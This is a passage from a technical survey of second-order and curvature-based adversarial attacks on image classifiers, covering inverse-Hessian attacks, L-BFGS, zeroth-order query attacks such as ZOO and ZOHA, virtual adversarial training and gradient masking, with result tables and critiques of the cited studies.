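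A small example shows the drawback. Suppose the input has two values, the correct class has probability 0.5, and two rivals have 0.4 and 0.1. Moving one unit along the first axis raises the first rival's score by 4 relative to the correct class, and moving one unit along the second axis raises the second rival's by 1. Then g = (1.6, 0.1), and H has 3.84 and 0.09 on the diagonal and −0.16 off it. Solving Hδ = g gives δ = (0.5, 2), which raises both rivals' relative scores by 2, matching the formula.

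The wrong class with the highest probability overtakes the correct class after a distance of 0.056 along the gradient. Along +H⁻¹g, the distance is 0.230, about four times as long, because most of the step goes towards the wrong class that is hardest to reach.

With only two classes there is a single rival, and this difference disappears. Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, give an exact split that makes the reason plain. They derive it for the weights, but the algebra is the same for the input:

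JᵀAJ = (q/(1 − q)) ggᵀ + (1 − q)·K.

The first term adds curvature only along the gradient. K is the covariance of the rival classes' score gradients, with each rival weighted by its share of the remaining probability. With two classes, K is zero, so the gradient, H⁺g and the dominant eigenvector are parallel. Curvature then affects only the length of the step, and rescaling the step to the budget removes that effect. With more classes, curvature can change the direction only if several rivals have noticeable probability and their scores respond differently to the input.

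Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) show a related result for networks with many classes in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. If the network gives one class a high probability and the other classes split the rest equally, H is close to rank one and its main eigenvector is nearly parallel to g. They wanted to build saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Their second-order map multiplies g by (λI − H)⁻¹, the same form as the trust-region step.

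On 1,000 ImageNet images, the inverse-Hessian and plain gradient maps nearly coincided when the network was confident and differed when it was not. A network with sigmoid units, which the paper's proof does not cover, showed the same pattern.

This counts against second-order attacks on confident predictions, but it does not imply that +H⁺g is close to the gradient there. The rank-one approximation drops the smallest eigenvalues, whose directions the pseudo-inverse amplifies most.

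### The two attacks

Yao and colleagues define one attack for each norm:

- **FHSM**, for L∞: δ = ε·sign(H⁻¹g).
- **L2HESS**, for L2: δ = ε·H⁻¹g/‖H⁻¹g‖₂.

Replacing H⁻¹g with g turns them into FGSM and the ordinary L2 gradient step. Both use the plus sign.

To approximate H⁻¹g they used an inexact Newton method, which stops before solving Hδ = g completely, with conjugate gradients as the solver. Hayami (2018), in *Convergence of the Conjugate Gradient Method on Singular Systems*, sets out the algorithm. It starts from δ = 0, with the residual r and the search direction d both equal to g, and repeats three steps:

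1. Compute Hd and the step length α = (r·r)/(d·Hd).
2. Add αd to δ and subtract αHd from r.
3. Set the new d to r + βd, where β is the new value of r·r divided by the old one.

Each round requires one Hessian-vector product. The semidefiniteness theorem matters here because the step length makes sense only if d·Hd is positive. After one round, δ is still a multiple of g, so stopping there would reproduce the first-order attacks exactly.

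The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The L∞ budgets were 0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and the L2 budgets were 2.8 and 1.2. The two MNIST budgets match in L2 length, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 2.8. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended networks in per cent. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

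| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32 | 79.46 |
| FGSM | 60.37 | 15.25 |
| FHSM | 82.04 | 29.64 |
| L2 gradient | 14.32 | 12.37 |
| L2HESS | 33.21 | 22.93 |
| FGSM, ten steps | 77.27 | 4.46 |

The inverse-Hessian attack did worse than its first-order counterpart in all four comparisons, by 10.6 to 21.7 percentage points, even though it needed extra gradient computations. Yao and colleagues' figures show it doing worse on MNIST too, although they write that it looks good there.

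The MNIST results need some caution because ten steps of FGSM did less damage than one, which suggests poor tuning. On CIFAR-10 the ten-step attack was by far the strongest. It is also a fairer comparison than the one-step attack, since computing ten gradients is closer to the amount of computation a conjugate-gradient solver needs.

### Training on the attacks

Yao and colleagues then trained the original networks on each kind of adversarial example for five more passes through the MNIST training data and ten through CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five attacks, with accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images in the last column.

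| Attack used in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.44 | 16.93 | 79.46 |
| FGSM | 87.59 | 62.51 | 71.82 |
| FHSM | 83.60 | 49.71 | 74.34 |
| L2 gradient | 94.14 | 59.16 | 63.52 |
| L2HESS | 91.29 | 52.19 | 71.59 |
| FGSM, ten steps | 88.52 | 62.82 | 71.14 |

In each norm, training on the inverse-Hessian attack gave less protection than training on the gradient attack. It did not give the best protection even against the inverse-Hessian attack. On FHSM examples from CIFAR-10, the network trained on FHSM scored 62.75%, while the one trained on FGSM scored 66.04%. The networks trained on the inverse-Hessian attack kept more of their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, as expected after training on weaker perturbations.

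These figures probably overstate the robustness of all the retrained networks. Yao and colleagues computed every perturbation on the original network, then tested the retrained networks on the same images. An attacker with access to a retrained network would compute new perturbations for it.

### Why the attacks were weaker

One of the two explanations Yao and colleagues offer is numerical. They put the rank of H at no more than ten and report that this low rank caused problems for the solver. Low rank alone should not cause problems. Hayami shows that when g lies in the range of a positive semidefinite H, conjugate gradients starting from zero reach H⁺g in at most as many iterations as the rank of H, assuming exact arithmetic. For these networks, that is at most nine iterations.

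Rounding errors can still give g a small component outside the range of H. That component never leaves the residual, and each further iteration adds more of this error to δ. A large ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of H also slows the solver, according to Hayami's error bound.

Because the Hessian has low rank, an exact solution takes little compute. Singla and colleagues recover the non-zero eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from a C × C matrix, where C is the number of classes. This takes about 4.2 seconds for an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, and for ten classes the matrix is 10 × 10. Running the attacks with this exact H⁺g would show how much of their weakness came from the solver. Yao and colleagues did not do this and instead call for better preconditioning.

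Their other explanation is that an attack should push the input towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, rather than just maximise the loss. These goals are the same with two classes but can differ with ten. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, but between these values the prediction can be right or wrong. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pseudo-attacks" for perturbations that raise the loss without changing the predicted class.

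FGSM relies on the same loss, however, so a poor proxy weakens both kinds of attack. The poor proxy can explain the gap only if +H⁺g changes fewer predictions than FGSM for the same rise in loss. That is plausible, since +H⁺g spreads its effect evenly over all rival classes.

The evidence that Yao and colleagues cite for this explanation is weaker. They found that a network trained with batches of 512 had a smaller input gradient and a smaller top input eigenvalue than one trained with batches of 32, yet its test accuracy under FGSM was 12.94%, compared with 31.23% for the other network. Comparing two networks under one attack provides little evidence about which of two directions is better for attacking a single network.

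A simpler explanation is that +H⁺g is a poor direction even for raising the loss, because it shrinks the gradient's high-curvature components. When H is positive semidefinite, an L2 gradient step of any length gains at least as much from both the first-order and second-order terms of the quadratic model as a +H⁺g step of the same length. The 2018 theorem guarantees that H is positive semidefinite, so L2HESS could beat the L2 gradient only where the quadratic model was wrong.

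The work of Wei and colleagues gives another way to see this. For a softmax classifier, JᵀAJ is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ, half of δᵀJᵀAJδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the predictions before and after the perturbation. +H⁺g is therefore the direction that raises the loss most for a given change in the predictions. But an attacker has to limit the change in the image and has no reason to limit how much the predictions change.

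FHSM can also lose the one guarantee that +H⁻¹g has, because it takes signs. If g = (1, 2) and H has rows (2, 5) and (5, 13), then H⁻¹g = (3, −1). A small step in that direction raises the loss, but a small step along its signs, (1, −1), lowers it.

Yao and colleagues report accuracies but not the losses their attacks reached. If L2HESS had reached higher losses than the gradient step while changing fewer predictions, the decision boundary would be the better explanation. Lower losses would suggest that the direction itself or the solver was the cause.

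## Attacks that estimate the inverse Hessian from gradients or queries

The 2018 attacks solved Hδ = g separately for every image. A quasi-Newton method instead estimates the inverse Hessian from gradients it has already computed. Researchers used a quasi-Newton attack in 2013 when they first found adversarial examples for deep image classifiers.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes a classifier f assign a chosen wrong label l:

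minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a loss that is low when the network gives l a high probability:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalized. The method solves this problem for different values of c to find the one that changes the label with the least distortion. This is the largest c for which the label still changes, although the paper uses the word "minimum". The method would find the closest adversarial example exactly if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it finds an approximation.

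The solver was L-BFGS, the limited-memory form of the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno method, in a version that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. After each step it records the change in position s and the change in gradient y. On a quadratic function y = Hs, so an estimate B of the inverse Hessian should satisfy By = s. The BFGS update changes the old B to meet this condition:

B_new = (I − syᵀ/yᵀs) B (I − ysᵀ/yᵀs) + ssᵀ/yᵀs.

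If H = diag(10, 1), B starts as I, and the first step is s = (1, 0), then y = (10, 0) and the update gives B = diag(0.1, 1). The new B has the correct inverse curvature along the step and is unchanged along the other axis. L-BFGS keeps the last few pairs (s, y) and applies their updates directly to the current gradient, so it never stores B. For a CIFAR-10 image, ten pairs contain 61,440 numbers, compared with 9.4 million for the full matrix.

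Each search direction is minus B times the gradient of the objective. The solver chooses step lengths that keep yᵀs positive, which keeps B positive definite, so the direction always points downhill. Downhill is correct here because the attacker is minimising a penalised objective instead of maximising the loss in a ball.

The distance penalty also changes which matrix the solver inverts. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates the problem with the squared-distance penalty c‖r‖₂². The Newton step from the original image is then −(H_l + 2cI)⁻¹g_l, where g_l and H_l are the gradient and Hessian of the target label's loss. If H_l + 2cI is positive definite, this is the trust-region step for lowering that loss, with λ = 2c. An untargeted version, which minimises c‖r‖₂² minus the correct label's loss, gives (2cI − H)⁻¹g, the trust-region step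 from the earlier derivation. Searching over c therefore serves the same purpose as searching for the λ that fits a given radius.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image and network they tried. For a small sigmoid network trained on MNIST, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. In their illustration, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times as large, reduced accuracy only to 51%. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average adversarial distortion was only about 0.0065.

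The perturbations also worked to some extent on networks that weren't used to make them. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for one raised the other's error to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

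### Why first-order attacks replaced it

L-BFGS fell out of favour because it requires too much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that it reliably finds adversarial examples, but considered it impractical for adversarial training, which would need a constrained optimisation for each example at every training step, whereas FGSM needs one gradient. FGSM and PGD also suit current robustness tests, which check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack looks for the smallest distortion, so it must solve the optimisation problem again for each value of c.

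Researchers who still wanted the smallest distortion also moved to first-order methods. Carlini and Wagner kept a penalised objective but minimised it by gradient descent.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS attack*, attribute the decline of Hessian-based attacks to the computation and memory they require, and reduce both by changing only a few pixels. They rank the pixels by their influence on the prediction and run BFGS on the top k, so the estimate of the inverse Hessian has only k² entries. They report that the attack is about as strong as existing ones and takes a reasonable amount of computation.

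### Using curvature only to choose the start

Lee and Chandrakasan used BFGS only to choose the point where PGD starts. This was one of their remedies for three situations in which a first-order attack misses existing adversarial examples.

**Near-zero loss.** The input gradient is Jᵀ(p − e), so it approaches zero as the predicted probabilities p approach the correct answer e. On one small CIFAR-10 network, the images on which FGSM failed had an average loss of 0.0011 and an average gap of 18.7 between the two highest class scores, compared with 0.0643 and 7.2 where it succeeded. At a gap of 18.7, the second-highest class has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹, and the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The correct class's score then contributes nothing to the computed gradient. A large gap doesn't show that the network is robust, because doubling the weights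 and biases of the last layer doubles every gap without changing any prediction.

Second derivatives do not help here because JᵀAJ shrinks along with the gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan instead change the loss to one that rewards raising the probability of the second most likely class. The gradient of this loss is large when that class has almost no probability.

ReLU and max-pooling layers are not differentiable everywhere, so their gradients can change abruptly. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several neighbouring values, and an FGSM step of 8/255 changed which input was largest for 20.6% of these units in the same network. The remedy is to compute gradients as if these layers were smooth, without changing the network's outputs. For PGD, this usually changes the measured accuracy by a percentage point or less. For FGSM on a larger network trained on photographs of house numbers,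 it lowered the accuracy from 49.7% to 39.7%.

Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on large weights (weight decay) that grew stronger during training. Against five steps of PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5, this network kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. Against 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so its apparent robustness came from stopping the attack early.

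To find adversarial examples sooner, they replaced PGD's random start with one of two alternatives, each of which costs two gradients:

- **Eigenvector start.** Draw a random unit vector d, estimate Hd by a finite difference, and start at distance ε along Hd. This is one step of power iteration, which turns a random vector towards the dominant eigenvector.
- **BFGS start.** Draw a small random vector d and measure the change in gradient y between x and x + d. Apply one BFGS update to the identity matrix, with s = d, and start at distance ε along +Bg.

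They then compared the attacks at a total of five gradients each, so the new starts left room for only three PGD steps.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, five steps | 7.11% |
| Eigenvector start, three steps | 4.82% |
| BFGS start, three steps | 3.60% |

With five gradients, both starts found more adversarial examples than plain PGD. But plain PGD found nearly all of these examples when run for 100 steps, so the gain is in speed.

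It is less clear that the inverse Hessian explains the improvement. One update measures curvature along only one random direction out of 3,072, so B is still far from H⁻¹. If all the curvature lay along the gradient, as it does with two classes, y would be parallel to g. The condition By = d would then make Bg a multiple of d, and the BFGS start would be an ordinary random start with its sign chosen to go uphill. That should help very little, so the result suggests that this network has useful curvature in other directions. A comparison with a start from one full-length gradient step would have helped.

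Lee and Chandrakasan store B as a full matrix and warn that this may force smaller batches. Storing it is unnecessary because, when the formula is multiplied out, Bg is g plus multiples of d and y, whose coefficients take a few dot products to compute.

The three remedies together lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD only slightly, from 65.58% to 64.82% at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

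### ZOO and its Newton variant

Many attackers can send inputs to a model but cannot compute its gradients. If the model returns class probabilities, they can estimate derivatives from differences between outputs. These methods are called "zeroth-order" because they use only function values.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the slope and curvature of the attack objective F along pixel i from the same queries:

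ĝᵢ = (F(x + heᵢ) − F(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

ĥᵢ = (F(x + heᵢ) − 2F(x) + F(x − heᵢ)) / h²,

where eᵢ changes pixel value i alone and h = 0.0001. The curvature needs only one extra query, F(x), which all pixels share. A full gradient is expensive, though. An Inception-v3 network takes 268,203 input values, so one gradient costs 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates 128 randomly chosen values at a time.

ZOO-Newton changes value i by −ηĝᵢ/ĥᵢ if ĥᵢ is positive and by −ηĝᵢ otherwise, where η is the step size and ĝᵢ and ĥᵢ are the estimated first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that value. The attacker is minimising the loss, and dividing by a negative ĥᵢ would move the value in the direction that increases the loss. ZOO-Newton uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, so it ignores interactions between pixels.

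Chen and colleagues compared the Newton version with one that uses Adam, a first-order optimiser that scales each step using a running average of past squared gradients. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular label. Each cell gives Adam's figure first and Newton's second.

| Test | Success (%) | Mean L2 distortion | Minutes per attack |
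|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100 / 100 | 1.496 / 1.515 | 1.38 / 2.75 |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9 / 98.9 | 1.987 / 2.057 | 1.62 / 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100 / 100 | 0.200 / 0.236 | 3.43 / 4.41 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8 / 97.0 | 0.399 / 0.542 | 3.95 / 4.40 |

Newton was slower and needed larger perturbations in all four tests, with success rates that were practically the same.

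ZOO's loss partly explains this. It is the difference between two log-probabilities, cut off at a minimum value. The softmax normalisation cancels in the difference, leaving the gap between two class scores. In a ReLU network that gap is linear within each piece, so its second derivatives are zero. On MNIST, the objective's only exact curvature therefore comes from the squared distance, and it equals 2 for every pixel. An exact Newton step would divide all the slopes by the same number, making it gradient descent with a different step size.

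Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can also shift an objective value between 1 and 2 by 6 × 10⁻⁸. Errors of that size change ĝᵢ by at most 0.0006 but can change ĥᵢ by as much as 24, because the formula for ĥᵢ divides by h² = 10⁻⁸.

On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used the Adam variant with a limit of 1,500 iterations per image, or about 384,000 queries, and succeeded on 88.9% of images.

### Hessian-aware random queries

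Ye, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, reduced the number of queries by probing random directions instead of single pixels. Given an approximate Hessian H̃, they draw b directions u from a Gaussian distribution with covariance H̃⁻¹ and compute

g̃ = (1/b) Σ [(F(x + μu) − F(x)) / μ] u.

For small μ, the quotient is close to u·g. The average of (u·g)u is the covariance of u times g, so g̃ estimates H̃⁻¹g without a separate inversion step. The attacker moves by −ηg̃ and projects the result back into the L∞ budget.

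The ZOHA attack was tested with two ways of obtaining H̃, its estimate of the Hessian. ZOHA-Gauss measures second differences along random directions and takes their absolute values so that H̃ is positive definite. ZOHA-Diag uses a diagonal matrix of averaged squared gradient estimates, much as Adam does, and needs no extra queries. Either version can add descent checking (DC), which draws more samples when a step fails to lower the objective.

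The table shows their untargeted attacks on a small MNIST network and on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. PGD-NES is PGD with a gradient estimated from ordinary random directions.

| Attack | MNIST success (%) | MNIST median queries | ImageNet median queries | ImageNet mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 77.18 | 13,300 | 12,700 | 14,199 |
| PGD-NES | 81.55 | 5,800 | 1,500 | 2,283 |
| ZOHA-Gauss | 85.06 | 3,612 | 1,212 | 2,259 |
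| ZOHA-Gauss-DC | 88.80 | 2,152 | 1,124 | 1,959 |
| ZOHA-Diag | 90.37 | 4,500 | 800 | 1,149 |
| ZOHA-Diag-DC | 91.90 | 2,460 | 561 | 945 |

All six attacks succeeded on every ImageNet image. Targeted attacks took far more queries there, with a median of 11,270 for PGD-NES and 6,273 for ZOHA-Diag-DC.

Ye and colleagues credit these savings to Hessian information, but the evidence for this is weaker than the totals suggest. ZOHA-Diag, the best variant on ImageNet, uses squared slopes instead of second derivatives. ZOHA-Gauss does measure second differences, but its mean query count was almost the same as that of PGD-NES in the untargeted ImageNet test, though it saved about 30% in the targeted test. Part of the gain also comes from descent checking, which Ye and colleagues did not try with PGD-NES.

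Their loss is also a gap between class scores, and both networks use ReLU, so the exact Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the second differences in ZOHA-Gauss can only detect kinks between linear pieces within the probing distance. Their proof of faster convergence assumes a smooth, strongly convex function and covers a version that estimates the top eigenvectors, which they considered too demanding for attacks.

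Later methods tried to estimate curvature more efficiently. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) avoids the extra queries needed for the Hessian by using the Fisher information, which comes from the same queries as the gradient estimate. *Hessian Inverse Approximation as Covariance for Random Perturbation in Black-Box Problems* (2020) also samples according to an inverse-Hessian estimate. In a search for one perturbation that works on many images, it lowered the loss faster than an Adam-style attack at 60 queries per iteration. On MNIST, the method in *Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods* (2022) succeeded in every case and had a lower mean query count than ZOHA-Gauss-DC, but a higher median.

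### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

Work on Hessian-aware queries continues, mostly as general optimisation research with attacks as one test. *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2018 work, adds logistic regression experiments. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimate (H + λI)⁻¹g from the same queries used to estimate the gradient. They reduce noise by subtracting the average function value and reusing queries from earlier steps.

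In an attack on a small MNIST network, Qiu and colleagues' method needed a third as many iterations as plain zeroth-order descent, even without reusing queries. First-order methods have improved by similar means. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a 5.92-fold speedup on MNIST from reducing the noise in the gradient estimate alone. The two speedups come from different update rules, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In Qiu and colleagues' own comparison, their second-order method with query reuse needed fewer iterations than the 2025 first-order method.

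That advantage may not extend to large images. Even with noise-free queries, Qiu and colleagues' bound on the squared error of their Hessian estimate grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs. The bound is about seven million times larger for ImageNet's 150,528 inputs than for MNIST's 784, although the true error may grow more slowly.

Many commercial systems return only the top label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, focusing on budgets below 100 queries. In an untargeted attack, the attacker learns from each answer only whether the label has changed. A hundred such answers are far too few to estimate even the diagonal of an ImageNet Hessian.

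The leading attacks under an L∞ budget instead search for a good pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each input value. They flip the signs of whole blocks and keep a flip if it brings the decision boundary closer. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough queries and small selection errors, the pattern found by this kind of search approaches the sign of the gradient, which is the FGSM direction.

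The paper's improved attack starts from a better pattern, which it draws from the image's frequency statistics without any queries. On ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance to the decision boundary along this pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.339 for the previous best attack's starting pattern. The search then flips connected runs of equal signs together, which reduces about 150,000 separate choices on ImageNet to between 6,000 and 20,000.

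## Attacks along the direction of greatest curvature

Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ shrinks its components in the most curved directions. Several attacks instead follow the dominant eigenvector u₁, the direction that the best L2 step approaches as the budget grows. The usual argument for these attacks assumes that the gradient is zero at the starting point, which reduces the quadratic model to ½δᵀHδ. If the eigenvalue λ₁ of u₁ is positive, the model's maximum within an L2 budget ε is ½λ₁ε², reached at δ = ±εu₁.

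A classifier can have such a point between two wrong classes. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.5 and two wrong classes have 0.25 each. Moving one unit to the right raises the first wrong class's score by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. The two effects cancel, so the gradient is zero, but the second derivative is 0.5 and the loss rises on both sides. A wrong class overtakes the correct one at a distance of 0.69 in either direction. FGSM can't find either direction here because it uses only the gradient at this point. PGD can if it starts slightly to one side, because the gradient there points away from the centre.

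A small but nonzero gradient does not justify attacking along u₁ in the way a zero gradient does, because a confident network's Hessian shrinks along with its gradient. With two classes, the second-order gain stays at about ½ε‖w‖ times the first-order gain, where w is the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score.

### Power iteration and virtual adversarial training

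Computing all the eigenvectors of H takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. Power iteration approximates u₁ using only products with H:

1. Draw a random unit vector d.
2. Compute Hd.
3. Scale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then return εd.

Each round multiplies the component of d along uᵢ by λᵢ, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue comes to dominate. With H = diag(10, 1), a d that starts 84 degrees from u₁ is 45 degrees away after one round and 6 after two. The method fails if d starts exactly perpendicular to u₁. If the strongest curvature is downward, the method converges to that direction instead, which is the wrong one for an attacker.

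Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, used this method to train classifiers whose predictions change smoothly with the input. They looked for the perturbation r that maximises

D(r) = KL[p(x) ‖ p(x + r)],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the perturbation. D is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is exactly zero. A gradient attack has nothing to follow at the starting point. For small r, however, D(r) ≈ ½rᵀHr, where H is now the Hessian of D, and the best perturbation lies along the dominant eigenvector. Since D is at a minimum, H has no negative eigenvalues to lead power iteration astray.

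The zero gradient also saves a computation. A finite difference for Hd normally subtracts the gradient at the starting point, but that gradient is zero here, so Hd ≈ ∇D(ξd)/ξ for a small distance ξ. Each round then computes one gradient at ξd and scales it to length 1. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) set ξ to 10⁻⁶ in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, the longer version of the work, and used a single round because more rounds brought no substantial improvement. A full training update takes three backpropagations.

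One round is enough, probably because H has low rank. For a ten-class network, the Hessian of D has rank at most nine. On average, a random d for a CIFAR-10 image has only 0.3% of its squared length in those nine directions, and multiplying by H once removes the rest.

Miyato and colleagues compared the method with random perturbation training, which uses the same penalty but skips power iteration. The table gives percentage error rates on clean test images. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

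| Training data | Random direction | One round of power iteration |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56 | 14.87 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 8.41 | 6.83 |

For small perturbations, perturbing in a random direction penalises the average eigenvalue of H, while perturbing in the direction found by power iteration penalises the largest. The gains are biggest on MNIST with few labels, where the method can also use the unlabelled images because D does not depend on the correct class. These results measure generalisation, not attack strength. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library's manual, includes the method among its attacks but notes that it is not meant to cause misclassification.

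Power iteration is also a limiting case of gradient ascent. A gradient step of size α on ½dᵀHd moves d to d + αHd. As α grows, rescaling this vector to length 1 gives a result that approaches Hd/‖Hd‖, which is the power iteration update. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives this limit for an attack that maximises the change in a network's linearised output. First-order attacks with long steps can therefore behave much like power iteration.

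Power iteration does not determine the sign of u₁, because u₁ and −u₁ give the same value of δᵀHδ. When the gradient g is not zero, the attacker chooses the sign that makes g·u₁ positive, because Q(εu₁) exceeds Q(−εu₁) by 2ε(g·u₁).

### A second-order attack on adversarially trained networks

Li, Chen, Wang and Carin turned this idea into an attack on the cross-entropy loss in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness* (2018). They described it as stronger than existing attacks on adversarially trained models. The attack appears as ASOD in later comparisons. Its fullest test is in a 2019 workshop paper by Li, Chen and colleagues, *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*.

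They argue that adversarial training often flattens the loss around the training images, so the gradient nearly vanishes and PGD explores inefficiently, even though adversarial examples still exist. As evidence, they show that gradients during a PGD attack are much smaller on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one. They conclude that the attacker should follow the dominant eigenvector, and they use Miyato and colleagues' formula, which scales the gradient at x + ξd to length 1.

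The formula does not carry over to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient g at x is generally not zero. The gradient at x + ξd is approximately g + ξHd, so without subtracting g, a small ξ gives almost the ordinary gradient.

To reduce the randomness, Li and colleagues then average the gradient over Gaussian noise:

ḡ = E[∇L(x + d)], with d drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Each step moves the image by αḡ/‖ḡ‖ and projects it back into the budget. But d and −d are equally likely, so Hd averages to zero, and the curvature term that motivated the attack disappears. Even where g is zero, the average has no component along u₁ to this order. With a finite number of draws, the Hd terms don't fully cancel, and what remains has a random sign. The attack climbs a smoothed loss, averaged over nearby images.

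*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2019), the final version of the 2018 paper, no longer mentions second derivatives. It describes the technique as averaging the gradients of randomly perturbed samples.

Li and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST with an L2 budget of 4.0 and an L∞ budget of 0.3. They used four kinds of adversarial training: standard PGD training; TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and adversarial images; ensemble training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks; and ATDA, which uses domain adaptation. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for some of the networks.

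| Training | L2 PGD | L2 second-order | L∞ PGD | L∞ second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L2 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Standard, L∞ | 92.8 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| Standard, both norms | 73.2 | 18.3 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| TRADES, L2 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| TRADES, L∞ | 91.7 | 3.2 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Ensemble, L∞ | 65.3 | 65.8 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| ATDA, L∞ | 63.6 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |

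The most striking result is that accuracy fell from 92.8% to zero under an L2 attack with a budget of 4.0 on the standard L∞-trained network. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their L∞-trained MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under L2 PGD even at a budget of 4.5. A budget of 4.0 is large enough to turn 16 black pixels white. Li and colleagues also tried a budget of 2.0, and their attack reduced accuracy to 41.04%.

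### Curvature, noise or a change of norm

The large gains appear when an L2 attack targets a model trained on L∞ examples, alone or mixed with L2 examples. When training and attack used the same single norm, the second-order attack beat PGD by at most 1.6 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons, and by 10 points in the eighth, TRADES in L2. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that if a flat loss were the whole problem, PGD should also have struggled within the L∞ budget.

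They found a different explanation in the first layer of an L∞-trained MNIST network. Three of its filters acted as thresholds, outputting zero until a pixel value passes about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an L∞ perturbation of 0.3 hardly ever switches these filters, and the loss stays smooth enough for PGD to follow its gradient. An L2 attack may change a few pixels by much more than 0.3. But a black background pixel starts below both thresholds, so its gradient through these filters is zero and gives PGD no information about which pixels to change.

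This is gradient masking, and the exact Hessian also misses the threshold because an inactive ReLU unit contributes nothing to the first or second derivative. Noise can reveal the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 16% of draws push a black pixel past 0.3, so the average includes the slope above it.

Attacks that use no derivatives confirm that PGD missed adversarial examples. At an L2 budget of 2, Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD but only 14.0% under the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label. PGD was the stronger attack on their L2-trained network, which kept 74.7% accuracy under PGD and 81.7% under the boundary attack. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) had already found that label-only attacks could do better than gradient descent on the L∞-trained network.

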